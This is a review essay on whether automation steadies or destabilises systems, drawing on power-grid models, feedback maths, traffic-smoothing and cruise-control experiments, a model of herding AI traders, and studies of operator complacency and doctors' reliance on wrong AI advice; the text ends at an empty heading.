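The case for fragility holds only if automation greatly increases the number of faults, or if the remaining failures do much more damage than the ones it prevents because they are larger, affect many sites at once or are harder to recover from.

Cook comes closest to stating the whole premise. He writes that technology introduced to remove frequent, minor failures may create opportunities for rare ones with greater impact. Because these are rare, an organisation may make several more changes before one occurs, which makes it hard to see what part the technology played. He gives no figures to show whether the extra damage would be close to ten times as great.

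Perrow gives reasons to expect larger failures and shared ones. He identifies complex systems partly by their common-mode connections, in which several parts depend on the same component and fail with it. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, adds that concentrating hazardous materials, populations and control of infrastructure makes disasters worse. But he thought catastrophes were hard to produce, because so many conditions have to coincide. His encyclopedia entry cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as disastrous as Bhopal but were not.

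Automation can reduce total damage even if it makes many plants fail at once. Suppose 50 plants like the one in the example use the same software, and every two years a single fault causes an accident at all of them. That averages 25 accidents a year, compared with 250 when people ran the plants by hand. The automated plants do more damage overall only if 50 simultaneous accidents do more than ten times as much damage as 50 separate ones. This could happen if each plant normally relies on its neighbours for repair crews or spare capacity, or if customers can manage without supplies from one plant but not from all of them.

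Bainbridge supplies the premise about recovery, because operators discover hidden faults late and, being out of practice, respond badly. Kalache and Hochstein make the same claim about AI agents. Kalache's prediction fits the invented example closely. If damage depends on how long an outage lasts, and an incident used to take two hours to fix, the remaining incidents would have to take more than 20 hours each for the company to be worse off. Woods and Dekker's sequence adds less support. Its closer links could help a failure spread, but it mainly explains why the failure comes as a surprise.

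Research on power grids gives the premise some support. According to AIP Publishing's summary of *Does size matter?*, a study by Carreras, Newman and Dobson, grid-wide blackouts are highly unlikely but can dominate the total cost of blackouts. They also take longer to bring under control than blackouts in a smaller grid, where utilities can call for help from surrounding regions.

Preventing small failures can cause large ones. In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues simulated a grid that engineers keep upgrading, and found that efforts to reduce small blackouts sometimes made large ones more frequent. One possible reason is that engineers in models of this kind strengthen lines after they fail, so a grid with fewer small blackouts may get fewer upgrades and carry more strain.

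Whether automation destabilises a power grid depends on how the automation is designed. *Effects of dynamic-demand-control appliances on the power grid frequency* (Tchawou Tchuisseu, Gomila and colleagues, 2017) modelled smart appliances that delay switching on when the grid's frequency strays from normal. The appliances reduced small and medium fluctuations but could make large ones more likely, because the delayed tasks still had to run later. *Reduction of power grid fluctuations by communication between smart devices* (Tchawou Tchuisseu, Gomila and Colet, 2018) let groups of appliances coordinate so that some switched on as others switched off. The backlog of delayed tasks fell to a tenth of its previous size, and the large fluctuations shrank significantly or disappeared.

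*Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts* (Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues, 2020) tested a related rule on a model grid with 400 nodes. Devices postponed sudden bursts of demand at busy times and restarted them at random once demand had fallen, so that they did not all come back together. This reduced the number of blackouts without making the largest ones more likely, although medium-sized blackouts became somewhat more common. The rule kept blackouts down to the level of a grid without bursts, except when the bursts were large.

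## The view that it depends on gain, delay and similarity

The simulated smart appliances made large swings on the grid more likely when they all postponed their tasks, and less likely when some switched on as others switched off. People who hold the third position consider this typical. They think the outcome depends on how strongly and how late each device reacts, and how many others react the same way.

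Control engineers have long designed machines on this principle, and researchers now apply it to AI. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that components that behave well individually don't always form a system that does. This view is easier to test than the other two because it predicts that changing the setting can turn damping into amplification even if the machine stays the same.

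### A worked example

Let x be how far something has strayed from its proper value, such as a grid's frequency from 50 Hz. At each step, automation pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with total gain k:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t) = (1 − k)·x(t)

Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − k, so the deviation shrinks towards zero if k is between 0 and 2. With k = 0.5, it halves at every step. With k = 1.5, it also halves in size, but the automation overshoots, so the deviation changes sign each time. If k is above 2, each correction leaves a larger deviation in the opposite direction.

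Now suppose the automation acts on the previous step's reading:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0. When k is above ¼, the roots are complex, with size √k, so the deviation swings back and forth while its size changes by a factor of about √k per step. It settles only if k is below 1, so one step of delay halves the safe range.

If one device with a gain of 0.15 acts alone, the system settles with or without the delay. Ten identical devices acting together have a gain of 1.5, and the system then settles quickly without the delay but diverges with it. In the table, the system is at rest until a deviation of 1 appears at step 0.

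| Devices | Total gain | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, prompt | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| One, late | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Ten, prompt | 1.5 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Ten, late | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 3.63 |
| Ten, half of them late | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.36 | 0.43 | 0.38 | −0.23 |

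The ten late devices destabilise the system because they keep correcting the original deviation after it has gone. At step 2 the deviation is already −0.5, but they are still responding to the earlier reading of 1, and they drive it to −2. Real swings would not grow forever, because a valve would be fully open, a trader would run out of money or an exchange's circuit breaker would halt trading.

The change from settling to diverging is abrupt. Six late devices with a total gain of 0.9 settle, but adding a seventh raises the total to 1.05 and they diverge. The seventh is identical to the others, so testing it alone would reveal nothing wrong. If each device has a different owner, perhaps nobody knows the total. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that interactions between AI agents from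 different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

The last row of the table shows the effect of similarity. The total gain is still 1.5, but the deviation dies away because half the devices respond promptly and half respond late. Similarity also matters when devices misread the deviation. If all ten are wrong by 1 unit in the same direction, they push the system 1.5 units off course. If their errors are independent and typically about 1 unit, the errors mostly cancel and the typical push is about 0.5 units (0.15 × √10).

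### One automated car on a circular track

Road traffic is a good test of this view because each driver reacts to the car ahead after a short delay. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 cars on a 260-metre single-lane circular track. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead as in rush-hour traffic and to catch up if a gap opened. A stop-and-go wave appeared after 79 seconds. At 126 seconds, the researchers switched one car to automatic speed control, with a person still steering. This car held a set speed whenever that was safe, letting the gap ahead open and close.

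The researchers raised the set speed in steps. At 7.5 metres per second the wave almost vanished. Compared with when it ran unchecked, the standard deviation of speeds fell by 81% and fuel use by 42.5%. Heavy braking fell from 8.58 events per vehicle per kilometre to 0.12, and 14% more cars passed per hour. At 8 metres per second the automated car was slightly faster than the traffic, so it kept catching up and having to slow down, and a wave returned. The standard deviation of speeds more than doubled but was still less than half its original level. The wave faded again when the researchers lowered the setting to 7.5, and came back when they switched the control off.

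A 7% change in one setting on one car thus made the difference between smooth traffic and a wave. In a second run, a trained driver followed the same rule by hand, holding a speed that an observer gave him, and cut the variation in speeds by about half. A third run used a controller that set its own target speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds. It cut the variation by 55%, but slightly fewer cars passed per hour.

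These figures compare the best period of control with the period of waves, in runs of ten minutes or less. The other drivers were also told to close gaps, which stopped them from smoothing the traffic themselves. A circular track favours the automated car because the traffic it has calmed comes round again in front of it, whereas on a highway the car would keep meeting new waves.

### Commercial cruise control

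Stern and colleagues suggested that the adaptive cruise control already fitted to some new cars could in principle do the same job, but tests of cars on sale found the opposite effect. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers behind a lead car for over 1,200 miles. They then fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour. A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from each car to the next, and the fitted models showed that all seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and longest following distances.

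They then checked one model on the road, with seven identical cars following a leader at 50 miles per hour. When the leader slowed by 6 miles per hour, each car slowed more than the one in front, and the last slowed by 25. That took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off. Because of the interaction between the cars, the driver suddenly had to take over when the most braking was needed.

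The slowdown grew from 6 to 25 miles per hour over seven cars, so each car enlarged it by about 23% on average. At that rate, the first follower would have turned a 6 mile-per-hour slowdown into one of roughly 7.4, which its driver might not notice. Because the effects multiply, one strongly damping car can offset several that amplify. If each ordinary car enlarges a slowdown by 23%, a car that cuts slowdowns by two-thirds would offset five of them, but not six.

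The fitted model also shows why lowering the gain isn't always the remedy. In it, a car adjusts its speed in response to two errors: the gap's departure from a target, with gain k₁, and the difference in speed from the car ahead, with gain k₂. The target gap grows with speed by T seconds of travel, and the readings of the gap and of the other car's speed arrive τ seconds late. The model implies that slow disturbances shrink from one car to the next only if

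2k₂(T − τ) + k₁T(T − 2τ) ≥ 2

With no delay, the left side is 2k₂T + k₁T², so a stronger response or a longer gap helps. A car that responds too gently drifts too close to the one ahead and must then go slower than it for a while to restore the gap, so the next car faces a deeper slowdown. Even with no delay, none of the seven cars would reach 1 at either following distance, so their responses were too weak for their gaps. Delay made the cars less stable. At its closest setting, the car in the road test had a T of 0.82 seconds and a fitted delay of 0.95 seconds. These values make both brackets negative, so no increase in gain could have made the car stable. The fitted delays are rough, since several were close to the one-second maximum allowed in the fit.

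The ten devices in the worked example needed less gain, while these cars needed more gain and less delay. Both cases fit the general claim that the outcome depends on gain and delay, but the safe range has to be worked out for each system. Longer gaps between cars also help. In simulation, the road-tested model amplified the slowdown far more gradually at its longest following distance than at its shortest.

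Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers in the same way, so their results don't show that cruise control makes traffic worse than people do. They caution that the systems might still amplify disturbances more slowly than people would. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), an earlier study of a 2015 electric car, also found instability, but some disturbances still shrank in simulated lines of moderate length.

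### The 100-car highway test

In November 2022, researchers tested wave-smoothing on Interstate 24 near Nashville, a highway that carries over 150,000 vehicles a day. They put 100 automated cars into the morning rush hour, expecting them to make up 1–3% of the traffic. Cameras along the road tracked every vehicle. Many of the automated cars used controllers that had learned by trial and error, described in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024).

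Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, measured the effect of one car, a Toyota RAV4, whose controller used fixed formulas and the kind of sensor readings its ordinary cruise control already used. The controller calculated three accelerations and chose the lowest. One kept the car able to stop if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as it could, one brought its speed towards the estimated average speed of the traffic, and one anticipated what the vehicle ahead would do. With this software, standard equipment could damp a traffic wave.

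Speed variance was 52% lower among vehicles up to 400 metres behind the smoothing car than among those ahead of it. The reduction shrank to 41% over the first 800 metres and 22% over the first kilometre, and over 1.4 kilometres the variance was 5% higher than ahead of the car. This pattern is consistent with human drivers starting to amplify small disturbances again behind the car. But the result comes from one car passing through one wave, and the researchers compared it with traffic ahead and in another lane, not with repeated runs with the controller off.

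The same car also had a small amplifying loop. When its radar lost the vehicle ahead, the controller could underestimate the speed of the traffic. The car would then slow down, and the gap could become too long for the radar to find the other vehicle again. The designers broke the loop by making the controller assume that the gap was growing steadily whenever the signal was missing, so that the car sped up.

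*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) lists a 12–16% reduction in carbon dioxide for the learned controllers, based on the highway data. That is well below the best fuel saving on the circular track, where the waves were about ten times as dense as on a real highway. The highway savings are also estimates, because the project used models to calculate energy use from vehicles' movements. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) describes a laboratory test of these models on a RAV4.

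Ji and colleagues also estimated how much smoothing could reduce emissions on the same highway. They reconstructed more than 500,000 journeys from nine weeks of weekday mornings and calculated the smoothest version of each that took the same time and never fell more than a tenth of a mile behind the original. The limit matters because earlier field experiments had found that other drivers cut into large gaps, and that those behind become impatient and tailgate. With the limit, passenger cars' emissions fell by 10–14%, depending on the lane. Allowing a gap of only 32 metres still cut them by 6–11%. These are estimates for ideal smoothing, not results from automated cars.

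The savings were smallest when traffic was worst, because no reasonable gap can absorb a long, deep slowdown. They ranged from about 17% on days with light waves to 2.5% on a day when an incident closed several lanes. This kind of damping therefore works mainly on everyday disturbances and does little against a serious shock.

Smoothing traffic can also reduce road capacity. In simulations for *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learned controllers cut energy use on one journey by over 15%, but the road carried 5% less traffic. Adding more automated cars brings diminishing returns. In *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025), one automated car reduced the fuel use of a simulated line of 20 by 16%, and a second raised the total saving to 21%.

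### Markets with equal volatility and unequal stress

On the highway, researchers could watch every car respond to the one ahead, but market regulators often don't know which traders are responding to whom, so they watch prices and volumes. In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, Aldridge (2026) proves that several of the usual statistics cannot distinguish damping feedback from amplifying feedback.

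In Aldridge's model, the market's return in each period is

r(t) = β × (sign of r(t−1)) + news(t)

Herd-followers buy after a rise and sell after a fall, which makes β positive. Contrarians do the opposite, which makes β negative. A market containing only herd-followers has the same turnover as one containing only contrarians, in equal number, because every trader trades one unit per period. In both markets the traders push the price by the same amount, upwards half the time and downwards half the time, so returns have the same distribution. Volatility is therefore identical, and so is any other measure that ignores the order of returns, such as how often large losses occur.

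The two markets differ in the order of their rises and falls. Suppose the news follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the traders' push is also s. In the herd-following market, traders push the price down again after a fall, so it rises only if the news is good enough to outweigh them. The chance of that is 15.9%, so a run of falls lasts 1/0.159 = 6.3 periods on average. In the contrarian market, traders push the price up after a fall, so the chance of a rise is 84.1% and a run of falls lasts 1.19 periods on average.

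"Stress" in this example means any period in which the price falls, so both markets are under stress half the time. If only falls larger than s count as stress and the push is slightly weaker, at 0.8s, the averages are 1.73 and 1.04 periods. Long runs still matter because losses accumulate. In the main example, the average run of falls lowers the price by about 7.4s in the herding market and 1.4s in the other. A firm trading with borrowed money might survive the smaller fall but not the larger one.

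The contrarian market has short runs, but it is just as volatile as the other and reverses direction in 84% of periods. The model also leaves out the danger that contrarians will overcorrect by more and more, as the ten late devices did in the worked example, since its traders always trade the same amount however far the price has moved.

Regulators would need to measure how each return relates to the one before. They could count how often consecutive returns have the same sign, which in the example is 84% of the time under herding and 16% with contrarians. They could also calculate the correlation between consecutive returns, which would be about +0.58 and −0.58 respectively. A third measure, the variance ratio, divides the variance of two-period returns by twice the variance of one-period returns. It is above 1 when moves tend to continue and below 1 when they tend to reverse.

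Strong feedback takes fewer observations to detect than weak feedback. By Aldridge's formula, when the push equals s, 27 observations are enough to tell herding from its opposite with at most a 5% chance of error. When the push is a tenth of s, about 2,700 are enough, and no test can achieve that error rate with fewer than about 80. A regulator might have to wait months for 2,700 hourly returns, and the traders may have changed their behaviour by then.

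The proof assumes that the news in each period is independent of earlier news, symmetric around zero and equally variable throughout. Real markets break the last condition, because turbulent periods cluster. Aldridge reports hourly data on three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. Runs of hours with losses above 2% lasted 1.09–1.13 hours on average, compared with 1.02–1.04 if hours had been independent. Aldridge attributes the longer runs to clustered volatility. The variance ratios, which herding would push above 1, were 1.010–1.017, statistically indistinguishable from 1. Even if the highest ratio reflected real herding, the model would imply average runs of falls of about 2.03 hours, against 1.97 with equally strong contrarians. Clustered volatility can therefore mask the effect the theorem describes, but these data give no sign of strong feedback over the full period. Aldridge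 recommends testing whether moves persist more when herding is heavier, after allowing for volatility.

Tests of a single trading program can miss the problem too. A herd-following program that sells half its maximum holding after each fall has nothing left to sell after two falls, so its own spells of stress last at most two periods, but its selling still prolongs the market's fall. As with the seventh device, the harm appears only when the program trades alongside others. The theorem does not address how alike real AI traders are.

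Aldridge also let profit-seeking traders learn whether to join the herd, oppose it or stay out. Opposing it always lost money in the model, because the herd's buying or selling tended to continue and every trade carried a fee. The outcome depended on how many traders joined the herd at the start. When 15% did, almost all of them ended up staying out, but when 40% did, 98% ended up joining. When everyone joined, the average run of falls lengthened from 2.62 periods to 3.59.

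Market makers, who earn a margin for taking the other side of trades, could supply the missing damping. On their own they shortened the average run to 2.00 periods. But they all left at once when the capital riding with the herd rose above 0.51 in the model's units, and they returned only when it fell below 0.21. A regulator who waited only until that capital fell just below 0.51 would therefore still have no market makers. A flat fee on every trade could drive out the riders but would never make trading against the herd profitable. A rebate for market makers would let them stay at higher levels of herding and return sooner after leaving.

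## Do people stop checking reliable automation?

People can damp a disturbance only if they notice it, and the case for fragility depends on operators noticing less as their automation improves. Psychologists have tested this since the early 1990s, at first mostly with students at desktop simulators and more recently with drivers and doctors. The experiments show fairly convincingly that people miss failures in automation they have got used to. They provide much less evidence about how much harm this does, or about how experienced crews behave in real control rooms.

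### A flight simulation with an imperfect monitor

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people operated a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants simultaneously steered to keep a marker on target, pumped fuel between tanks and supervised an automated system that monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, which participants had to catch themselves.

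For some participants, the automation's reliability was constant, at either 14 or 9 of every 16 faults caught. For others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was about the same in both groups, so they had a similar number of failures to find. Participants with the alternating automation caught 82% of the faults it missed, while those with the constant automation caught only 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

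Even the better version missed one fault in eight, which would be very poor performance in a real cockpit, so people stopped checking automation that was far from excellent. Consistent behaviour from one session to the next seems to have been enough to make them stop, whereas the alternating version kept giving them reasons to check again. A power grid's control software fails far less often, so people may check it even less, but laboratory sessions are too short to include a realistic number of such failures.

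In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to supervise. They caught nearly all the faults the automation missed, whether or not its reliability varied. So the people in the main experiment could see the faults when they looked, but they were busy steering and pumping fuel manually and left the gauges to the automation.

It is less clear that the constant group was complacent in the strict sense of checking less than the risk warranted. The researchers counted missed faults but did not work out how often an ideal operator would have looked at the gauges, and someone with two other tasks has good reasons to look away. Still, both groups had the same tasks and similar numbers of failures, and the group with alternating automation showed that people could catch four-fifths of them. The sampling model of a similar flight task also suggests that the constant group should have looked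 about as often as the other, because the best checking pattern in that model did not depend on reliability.

Later experiments produced the same pattern. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias either. That bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second person in the control room may be a weaker safeguard than staffing planners assume.

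The operators in these experiments missed failures because they were busy with other tasks, whereas Bainbridge worried about operators who lose concentration when nothing happens. A grid controller could have both problems on one shift if a quiet night is followed by a storm, when several things need attention at once and the automation gets the least attention.

### Ranking 18 experiments

Besides monitoring automation, operators have to take over when it fails, and how well they do so may depend on how much it was doing before. In 2014, human-factors researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. They expected a "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. With more automation, people would perform better while it worked and worse when it failed.

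In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate this with software that helps surgeons navigate inside the body. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) Surgeons with a more automated version should work faster and more accurately than those with a simpler one, but do worse if it fails or makes an error.

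The 18 experiments measured performance in different ways, such as the time taken to find a fault or the distance from a target, so the researchers compared rankings. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which counts how often two rankings agree. Take every pair of conditions in the experiment. If C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition had the better result, and D the number in which it had the worse one, then without ties

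τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose an experiment compares working by hand, an aid that diagnoses faults, and an aid that also recommends repairs. That gives three pairs of conditions. If performance improves at each step, τ is 1, and if it gets worse at each step, τ is −1. If more automation helps in two pairs and hurts in one, τ is 0.33. The researchers treated a difference as a tie unless it was statistically significant, and used a version of τ that adjusts for ties. They then averaged the results across experiments.

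| Measure | Average tau | Experiments where more automation was better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Performance after taking over | −0.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

All three averages differed significantly from zero in the expected direction. The benefit of more automation when it works is clearer than the harm when it fails, because only nine experiments measured how well people took over, and four of those found no harm. If there had been no ties, a tau of −0.34 would mean that people took over less well in the more automated condition in about two-thirds of comparisons.

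Tau measures order but not size. An aid that makes people one second slower to take over gets the same score as one that makes them ten minutes slower, provided both differences are statistically significant. The average of −0.34 therefore can't be used to calculate total harm in the way the invented plant example does. That calculation requires the share of failures people miss and the damage each one does, and the meta-analysis includes neither.

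Its most influential finding is that takeovers begin to suffer when automation goes from only helping people understand a situation to also choosing what to do about it. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for takeovers. The researchers suggested that people have to work out what state the system is in to choose an action, so those who no longer choose know less when they suddenly have to act. On this account, an AI agent that proposes a repair to a failing computer service is more likely to reduce its supervisors' awareness of the system than one that only summarises the logs.

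The explanation is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 is based on very little evidence. Only two of those six experiments measured takeovers, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and members of the meta-analysis team had worked on both. The range of participants was also narrow. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts.

### A dispute over a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals in *The absence of degree of automation trade-offs in complex work settings*. Their data came from a realistic simulation of a nuclear control room and had originally been collected for another purpose. As Wickens and colleagues describe it, a computerised system guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure-relief equipment. The simulation included a manual condition and three increasing degrees of automation, and at some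 point a valve failed to close.

Crews handled the stuck valve no worse with more automation, and their situation awareness scores rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that their results did not support the lumberjack model and that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in the plant's valve, not in the procedure system, which kept working throughout. A working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve, and more automation might help more. To test the lumberjack effect, the study would have had to switch the aid off without warning or make it recommend a wrong step. It also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not compare that with performance during a failure.

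The sample was also small, with eight crews in each condition. Only a fairly large difference would have stood out from the ordinary differences between crews, so finding no significant effect is weak evidence that there was none.

The two sides also disagree about what situation awareness is. Jamieson and Skraaning tested it by asking operators how important various plant readings were at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Unlike the test results, the operators' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered.

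The criticisms are good reasons to say that the study did not test the lumberjack effect, but the study is still relevant. Pumps and valves fail too, and someone deciding whether to install a procedure system would want to know that crews handled a stuck valve just as well with it as without it. This is modest evidence that automation steadies systems, but it doesn't show what happens when the procedure system itself is wrong.

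Wickens and colleagues are defending their own model, but they accept that the 2014 meta-analysis included few professionals in realistic settings, and they call its relevance to real control rooms an open question. A fairly simple experiment would help answer it, with enough trained crews, a measure of ordinary performance and an aid that sometimes fails.

### Drivers who look away

Studies of cars provide evidence from real roads, although it concerns drivers' attention rather than how they take back control. Partial driving automation controls steering and speed, but the driver has to keep watching and be ready to intervene. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with a total of 1,482 participants, that compared partial automation with manual driving.

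Drivers looked away from the road and other relevant areas more when the automation was on, by an average of 0.51 standard deviations, a medium effect by the usual convention. If glances follow a bell curve, the average driver using automation looks away more than about 70% of drivers do when driving by hand. The result held when the researchers left out glances at the instrument panel, which a driver might reasonably make to check on the automation. They also found no sign that studies with weaker results had gone unpublished.

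Results for side tasks such as texting were less consistent. In three simulator samples, drivers did many more side tasks with automation, an increase of 0.76 standard deviations. In seven samples from real roads, the increase was 0.11 standard deviations and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Perhaps drivers are more careful when they risk a real crash. The difference is a reason for caution about effect sizes measured in simulators, and most of the takeover experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis relied almost entirely on simulators.

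Vasta and Biondi also found no overall difference in mental workload, which is odd if automation relieves drivers of most of their work. Supervising may be a different job that is about as tiring. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look away to relieve boredom, but this does not fit well with their finding that the workload did not fall.

Some studies support the idea that people relax as they get used to the system. Reagan and colleagues followed ten drivers for four weeks and found that they handled their phones more with automation on than off, but only later in the study. Miller and Boyle found that glances away from the road grew longer towards the end of automated drives but not manual ones. In a study by Naujoks and colleagues, only drivers with previous experience of such systems did more side tasks when using one. These samples are small, and larger ones do not always show the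 same effect. Dunn and colleagues, using data collected over at least a year, found that a group of 30 drivers looked away more with automation but a group of 120 did not.

The meta-analysis supports the first step of the operator loop, in which people monitor less, but none of this evidence measures how many more emergencies they mishandle. US safety guidelines treat single glances away from the road of more than two seconds as a sign of distraction, and a car at motorway speed covers about 60 metres in that time. But a driver who looks away more often may still look back before anything happens.

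### Professionals given wrong AI advice

Older automation mostly worked or failed, but today's AI systems also give advice in fluent prose, sometimes with reasons and citations, and professionals have to decide whether to believe it. Researchers can plant errors in that advice and count how many people follow them. Most recent experiments are in medicine, where doctors usually consider one case at a time and may have longer to think than grid controllers or traders.

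AI advice often helps doctors on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In one, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In another, it improved their scores on managing patients, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its assessment before or after making their own.

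In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined when doctors changed their minds. They gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the advice. The gain in accuracy is an average over right and wrong advice, so it includes the harm from the AI's mistakes.

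Wrong advice can make people much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed, incorrectly, came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI system, and the 30% error rate is much higher than a hospital would accept, these figures show how people can respond to wrong advice rather than how often they make such errors at work.

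Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial with doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 of them. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group's suggestions were all correct, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

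Doctors given correct suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a mixture of correct and flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's suggestions were correct. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with correct suggestions, it got about 38% of the cases with flawed suggestions wrong, four times the first group's error rate. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed suggestions was probably larger still. But the trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the mixture left doctors better or worse off than working alone.

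Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalyses earlier experiments in which people answered before and after seeing an AI's advice. One involved 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. The AI was wrong on five of the 24 cases, and on those five the professionals' accuracy fell from 51.0% before the advice to 43.9% after it. In a similar experiment with 244 laypeople judging art, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 34.0% when the AI was wrong. In a third, 258 people planned trips, and their accuracy hardly changed after wrong advice, going from 47.3% to 45.7%.

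The table converts these results to error rates. A dash means that the comparison did not include that condition.

| Participants and task | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists, mammograms | – | 20% | 80% | – |
| Most experienced radiologists, mammograms | – | 18% | 55% | – |
| 223 dermatology professionals, misleading cases | 49% | – | 56% | – |
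| 244 laypeople, misleading art cases | 49% | – | 66% | – |
| 258 laypeople, misleading trip-planning cases | 53% | – | 54% | – |
| 46 dermatology physicians, all questions | 29% | – | – | 17% |
| 44 AI-trained physicians, first-choice diagnosis | – | 10% | – | 24% |

The gap between correct and wrong advice, as in the mammogram study, is a poor measure of harm because it combines the damage from bad advice with the loss of the help that good advice would have given. Comparing wrong advice with no advice is fairer, and by that measure the harm in Liu's data ranges from 1.6 to 17.2 percentage points. People who answer before seeing wrong advice may also find it easier to resist because they have already committed themselves, whereas radiologists in the mammogram study saw the suggestion while they were deciding.

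### How often wrong advice does damage

Some researchers report that automation bias is very rare. In a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that in 0.6% of observations, pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output. They adopted an error from the AI in 0.2% of observations. Much of the apparent contradiction with the mammogram study could come from differences in what each study counts.

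The lung figures are shares of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, while the mammogram figures count only cases with wrong suggestions. Chanda and colleagues' data allow both calculations. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of them. That is 35% of the cases where it could happen, but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. A hospital estimating total harm needs the 2.3% figure, but the 35% figure is the one to use when judging whether a person can serve as a safeguard against the AI's errors, and it isn't very reassuring.

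In the same study, physicians switched to the correct answer in 64% of the 171 cases in which they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Given this rate and the rate at which the AI's advice misled them, the advice would lower overall accuracy only if cases where it could mislead outnumbered cases where it could help by more than 1.8 to 1. In the study, cases where it could help were over three times as common as cases where it could mislead.

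AI advice can also introduce more errors than it corrects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 AI-supported assessments in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. Correct advice led experts to fix 29 judgements about whether the percentage was above a 25% threshold, but wrong advice overturned 38 correct ones, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, though the resulting errors seemed to be larger. That is worrying for emergency work, but the comparison is descriptive and rests on few cases.

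### What makes a wrong answer persuasive

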